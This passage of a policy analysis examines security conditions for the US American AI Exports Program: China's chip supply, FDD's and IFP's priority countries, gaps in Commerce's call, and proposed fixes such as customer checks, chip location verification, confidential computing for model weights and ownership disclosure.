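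Black-market prices also suggest that chips are scarce in China. Downing reported that racks of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. Chinese companies would have little reason to pay such prices, or to rent capacity in Malaysia, if domestic manufacturers could meet their needs. A country that cannot supply its own AI companies will struggle to equip foreign governments at the same scale, although Beijing could put a valued partner ahead of a domestic firm.

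IFP judges that China lags far behind the United States in large-scale chip deployment, but thinks it may compete for smaller sales by bundling modest numbers of chips with other technology infrastructure. Many developing countries don't need more than that. A ministry that wants translation software and a few racks of servers could plausibly turn to a Chinese supplier within months.

So the reply is strongest for small packages, which add little to anyone's ability to train a frontier model, and weakest for the giant clusters that alarm security critics. It could become stronger as Chinese factories expand, and an estimate that ends in 2025 doesn't cover their output since then. The reply also assumes that there is demand. IFP cites a one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled, and warns against building more than a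 market will use.

Instead of selling chips outright or refusing altogether, Washington can usually offer capacity in a US-operated cloud. But many governments want American technology without depending on America, as IFP acknowledges. If they reject the cloud for that reason, China can compete by offering enough computing capacity with fewer conditions, even if its offer doesn't match the American one.

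### Close allies or contested markets

FDD and IFP both support the Program and want security conditions, but they would direct its help to different countries. FDD puts close allies first and names Israel, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea. It calls Israel the ideal "trusted partner" and values Ukraine for its combat-proven AI systems. In FDD's view, the Program should strengthen the American military as well as American exporters.

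FDD would also have Commerce rank countries by how well they monitor investment by foreign adversaries, align their export controls with Washington's and protect research on university campuses. A country that did these things well would be less likely to misuse American computing power or let a rival use it.

IFP would instead concentrate scarce public money on contested markets such as Brazil and Indonesia, where it might affect whether buyers choose American technology. Japan and South Korea would probably buy American technology without the Program, so FDD's list is safer partly because it would change fewer buyers' decisions.

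Neither FDD nor IFP would prioritize the Gulf. FDD worries about Chinese investment there, while IFP thinks the American campaign in the region is already well under way and would spend the money elsewhere. Commerce's approach is closer to IFP's because it favors buyers who might otherwise choose a rival's technology.

IFP's choice of countries is easier to defend alongside its proposal to keep the chips under US operation wherever the buyer is not a close ally, which would offset some of the risk of dealing with less trusted partners. Commerce took a similar approach to partners, but its rules allow US-operated clouds without requiring them, so a package can reach a contested market as servers that the buyer owns.

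## Whether the security requirements are too weak, and what could be added

Under the Program's call for proposals, each consortium must describe the privacy and security measures in its package. It must also identify which American cybersecurity standards, or which comparable framework suited to the buyer's country, its protections would meet. Finally, it must describe its compliance program and any goods, destinations, uses or users that might raise export control problems.

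Commerce then considers four factors, none of which outranks the others: compliance with the Program's rules, the potential to advance the executive order's goals, "national security posture", and cybersecurity. The International Trade Administration set no limit on the number of packages and promised to designate every proposal that Commerce finds in the national interest. Consortia therefore do not compete for places, so excellent security gives a consortium no advantage over one whose security is just good enough.

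### What the call leaves out

Most of these rules require the applicant to describe its security but set no minimum level for it. The call gives two publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as examples of suitable standards. The Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes and leaves each organization to choose its methods. Special Publication 800-53B is more specific and sorts security controls into low, moderate and high baselines. Commerce does not say which baseline it expects, so two applicants could cite the same document and offer very different protection.

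The call also does not require know-your-customer (KYC) checks beyond existing export law or tracking of chips after delivery. Its fourth layer covers security for "AI models and systems", which would naturally include model weights, but the text never mentions weights or specifies who must be prevented from copying them. The call does not require anyone to test, before the package goes on the menu, whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

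After designation, a consortium has no duty under the Program to file reports or accept inspections, and the call sets out no procedure for withdrawing a designation. Officials keep some leverage because they provide each form of help only when they judge it to be in the American interest. They could stop promoting a package if they found a problem, but they would have to learn about it first.

The rules for subcontractors and local partners are another weak point. They bar companies controlled from a country of concern, but applicants generally do not have to name the companies in these roles. Commerce must therefore often rely on the consortium's assurance that the unnamed companies are eligible.

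Later guidance adds little. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* give one example of a poor national security posture: people associated with a consortium member are under criminal investigation or indictment over export controls. This could keep out a company with a bad record, but it doesn't show what a company with a clean record needs in its package. The guidance gives no example of inadequate cybersecurity.

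An on-demand consortium that sells only servers might not provide the security layer that every pre-set package must include, but Commerce could examine the customer before designating anything. The Department of Commerce's web page *AI Consortia* describes both routes and mentions no security conditions for either, though a short summary is weak evidence of what the full terms require.

### Vague criteria and the case for discretion

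Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, who criticized the brief selection criteria in Just Security, also object that Commerce never defines "national interest" and seems to use the phrase slightly differently each time. About three-quarters of the words in the four factors concern security, but Commerce lists topics without explaining what would satisfy it on any of them. An exporter deciding whether to pay for better protection therefore cannot tell whether the money would affect its application.

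Winter-Levy and Tawil want Commerce to condition its support on customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. They do not ask for a full scoring rubric, and they accept that discretion "has its place" when a strategy guides it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving Commerce some discretion. The packages differ so much that one detailed rule would fit few of them. A duty to track chips, for example, makes sense for a server sale but not for a cloud package like Salesforce's. Some countries have their own security standards, which a supplier must meet anyway. Reviewers may also have intelligence about a buyer that they cannot turn into a published criterion.

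Defenders can add that every transaction under the Program must comply with the export control rules, and that BIS can attach conditions to a license. This is a good answer for sales that need a license. When a sale doesn't need one, designation may be the government's only opportunity to ask for more than the law requires. If Commerce published minimum security requirements, it could still reject a package that met them or demand more for a risky destination.

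### Verifying customers and keeping records

IFP proposes the most detailed set of conditions, in an appendix to its comments on the Program. They would apply to packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of advanced computing power, while leaving small exports almost unrestricted. IFP does not specify how many chips would separate a large export from a small one.

Its model is BIS's Data Center Validated End User program, which approves selected data centers in advance so that they can receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, operators verify their customers, document how they use the chips and report on compliance. For the exports program, IFP would require:

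- a security plan that covers staff, networks and buildings, including how the consortium will report incidents;
- a certificate that the items will serve only approved commercial purposes, with no diversion to military, surveillance or other uses that conflict with American security interests;
- a commitment to keep the hardware at its approved location;
- prompt notice to BIS if the hardware changes hands or someone discovers a risk of diversion;
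- records of what arrived, when it arrived and where it is;
- a right for BIS to inspect the facilities and the records.

KYC checks work best against a careless front company. A firm that registered last month, owns no data center and orders 1,000 servers should not get past a seller who asks where the servers will go. The checks are weaker against a front company with a plausible business and local owners who hold shares for someone else. They also cannot predict whether a genuine buyer will decide to resell a year later.

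Usage records can help operators spot customers who misdescribe their work. If a tenant claims to run hospital software but keeps thousands of chips fully loaded for weeks, the operator has reason to ask whether the tenant is training a large model. The records would show how heavily the chips were used, but not necessarily what for. The operator keeping the records also earns money from the tenant, which is why IFP pairs record-keeping with inspections.

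The November 2026 rule has since added some of what the call omitted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now expects data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by persons in Macau or countries under American arms embargoes. The duty applies with or without a designation, but its purpose is to enforce controls on customers from those places. IFP's certificate would also restrict military and surveillance uses by the partner's own government. Because a certificate is only a promise, its value depends on whether BIS inspects the site and withholds later shipments after a breach.

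IFP also argues that early safeguards protect exporters from sudden rule changes, which can delay projects and add unexpected costs. It had named Malaysia and Indonesia as known transshipment points, and both came under the new license requirement in November 2026. A consortium already verifying its customers there would have had much of the information BIS now wants.

### Verifying where chips are

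For high-risk destinations, IFP would add location verification, a check built into the chip. In a common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must go both ways, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the request, the chip can be at most 400 kilometers away.

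A server in Singapore could use this method to confirm that a chip was still in or near Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. If someone had moved the chip to Guangzhou in southern China, roughly 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a smuggler who wanted to fake a nearby location would have to extract the key or otherwise defeat the chip's security.

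Location verification addresses resales, where sellers usually lose track of the chips. But it reveals a diversion only after the chip has moved, and a chip that stops responding might be stolen, broken or switched off. It would also miss a Chinese company that rents the chips over a network, because they would never leave the building. IFP reports that Nvidia has already implemented location verification on its Blackwell chips, which weakens the objection that the technology does not exist. Chips without the feature would need another form of checking.

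The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location verification for advanced chip exports generally. A location verification condition in the Program would cover only designated packages, and a buyer who disliked it could look for the same chips from a seller outside the Program. A general requirement would remove that option, but it would also apply to low-risk buyers.

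### Protecting model weights

Location checks don't protect model weights, because a thief can copy them without moving a chip. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, an administrator or intruder who can read the chip's memory may be able to copy them.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Jang (2025) describes how it works in *American AI Exports Program Comments*, a submission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The chip receives encrypted weights, decrypts them inside a protected area, runs the model there and encrypts the output before sending it. The hardware is designed to keep out the operating system, the data center's administrators and anyone with physical access to the machine. The developer therefore relies much less on the staff's honesty or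 the host country's laws.

Many central processors have had such protection for years, but they only coordinate an AI model's work. Specialized AI chips do the heavy calculation, so Jang argues that the protected area must extend to them. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to offer this, in 2023. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs described a way to connect AI chips without built-in support to a protected central processor, but they conceded that it "is not airtight". The H100 cannot use its built-in protection for large-scale training at full performance, although the newer Blackwell chips offer better support.

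Jang cites the research organization RAND, which ranks security in five levels by the attacker each must withstand. RAND recommends confidential computing for the top two levels, where the attackers include the most capable states. Jang asks Commerce to treat support for confidential computing as a factor in judging a package rather than a requirement. She also suggests outside audits and attack tests, since a chip can support it and still be badly secured. NIST wrote its guidance before the technology was generally available on AI chips, so Commerce could not simply cite a current NIST standard for it.

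Confidential computing protects the developer's weights but doesn't limit what the chips can compute. A buyer who owns the cluster could still send the American model harmful requests or replace it with another one.

None of these proposals would make tests for dangerous capabilities a condition of export. The closest is IFP's "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit", hardware and software that would let a buyer test American models for weapons-related risks and weaknesses in their safeguards. Confidential computing would let the buyer run the tests without seeing the weights. IFP proposes the toolkit to build foreign confidence in American models, so a bad result would warn the buyer but might not stop the sale. Commerce could instead require a test before designation, but a buyer who obtained the weights could retrain the model afterward, and the result would no longer apply.

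### Looking for smaller foreign stakes

Except for AI models, the call's limits on ownership from countries of concern apply only to majority stakes. A 40 percent Chinese stake in a company that supplies data systems, security software or applications would not by itself violate those limits.

FDD wants Commerce to set a much lower ownership threshold. It would require disclosure when someone under a foreign adversary's control or direction owns at least 10 percent of a participating firm, or 5 percent in higher-risk sectors such as health care and defense. Commerce could then consider whether to bar the firm.

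FDD justifies the thresholds partly by citing China's "golden shares", small holdings that carry special rights over a company's decisions. A percentage test can miss these shares, because a 1 percent holding can carry such rights and would fall below both thresholds. A rule that also covered board seats, vetoes and other special rights would catch them. Disclosure would also be of limited use against chip diversion, because it covers the firms in the consortium, while most known diversion runs through buyers and resellers.

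FDD also wants NIST to set cyber and physical security standards for exporters and revise them as threats change. The standards would cover data centers and the systems around them, including contractors' networks and communications links. This would help protect against attackers who enter through a supplier, and it would set a common minimum instead of letting each applicant choose its own framework.

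### Costs, delays and buyers' fears

*Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes requiring safeguards "scaled to the company's position in the AI stack". A chip maker might have to verify its chips' locations, a cloud operator to check tenants and a model developer to protect weights, while a firm that sells translation software would face lighter duties. However, if the cloud operator and the chip seller each assume the other has vetted the buyer, nobody may do it. The consortium's lead company, which already deals with Commerce on the group's behalf, could be responsible for preventing such gaps.

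Even proportionate conditions cost money, which worries some supporters of the Program. In discussing how to measure the Program's success, IFP warns that burdensome reporting could deter companies, damage trust with foreign partners and stretch the government's capacity. Compliance would burden smaller exporters most, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small sale. IFP's exemption for modest shipments would spare many of them.

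A plausible objection to adding requirements is delay, which is already a concern under the present rules. Commerce intended to decide on each complete application within 60 days, but it announced the first packages 139 days after applications closed. Extra checks would increase reviewers' workload unless Commerce hired more of them. IFP proposes to offset this with faster licensing for packages that meet the baseline, so that exporters get something in return for the added effort.

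Buyers may object more strongly than exporters. Just Security describes how France's decision to host its national Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud caused years of controversy over possible American access to the data. France eventually switched to a domestic provider. IFP warns that governments may buy American technology but keep it out of critical services if they fear Washington could use it against them.

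Confidential computing can reassure both sides because it can hide the buyer's data from the American operator and the developer's weights from the buyer. Inspections and location checks, by contrast, give Americans more information about a foreign facility, which a wary government might resist. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Asia-Pacific officials in August 2025 that the United States wanted them to have "AI sovereignty". A ministry might reasonably question whether American inspections of its data center are consistent with that goal.

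China's chip supply is limited, so Washington can still insist on conditions for large sales. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and extrapolates that American vendors made about 11 million, though these counts don't account for differences in performance. Chinese competition is stronger for small packages, which is another reason to exempt them.

### One package under the call and the proposals

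A hypothetical export package would send 5,000 advanced chips and an American medical model to a data center in Brazil. The eventual buyer, a Brazilian company, would own the chips and store the model's weights on them. A Chinese state fund would own 8 percent of the consortium member that supplies the health software.

| Feature of the package | Under the call | Under the proposals |
|---|---|---|
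| The Chinese fund's 8 percent stake | Below the majority threshold, so the supplier is eligible | FDD: the supplier must disclose it, because health care has a 5 percent threshold |
| The buyer is unknown at application | Commerce can designate the package anyway | IFP: the consortium must give assurances about users and uses |
| Model weights on the buyer's machines | The consortium describes its security measures | Jang: Commerce considers whether the chips support confidential computing |
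| The buyer later sells 500 chips locally | No duty under the Program to tell Commerce | IFP: the hardware must stay at its approved location, and BIS must hear of any sale |
| Security at the data center | The consortium chooses a suitable framework | FDD: NIST sets the standard |

Because Brazil is one of the five countries in the November 2026 rule, BIS could also ask about the buyer and attach license conditions before the servers shipped. If the same package went to a country where the chips needed no license, the consortium's own checks on the buyer would be the main protection before shipment.
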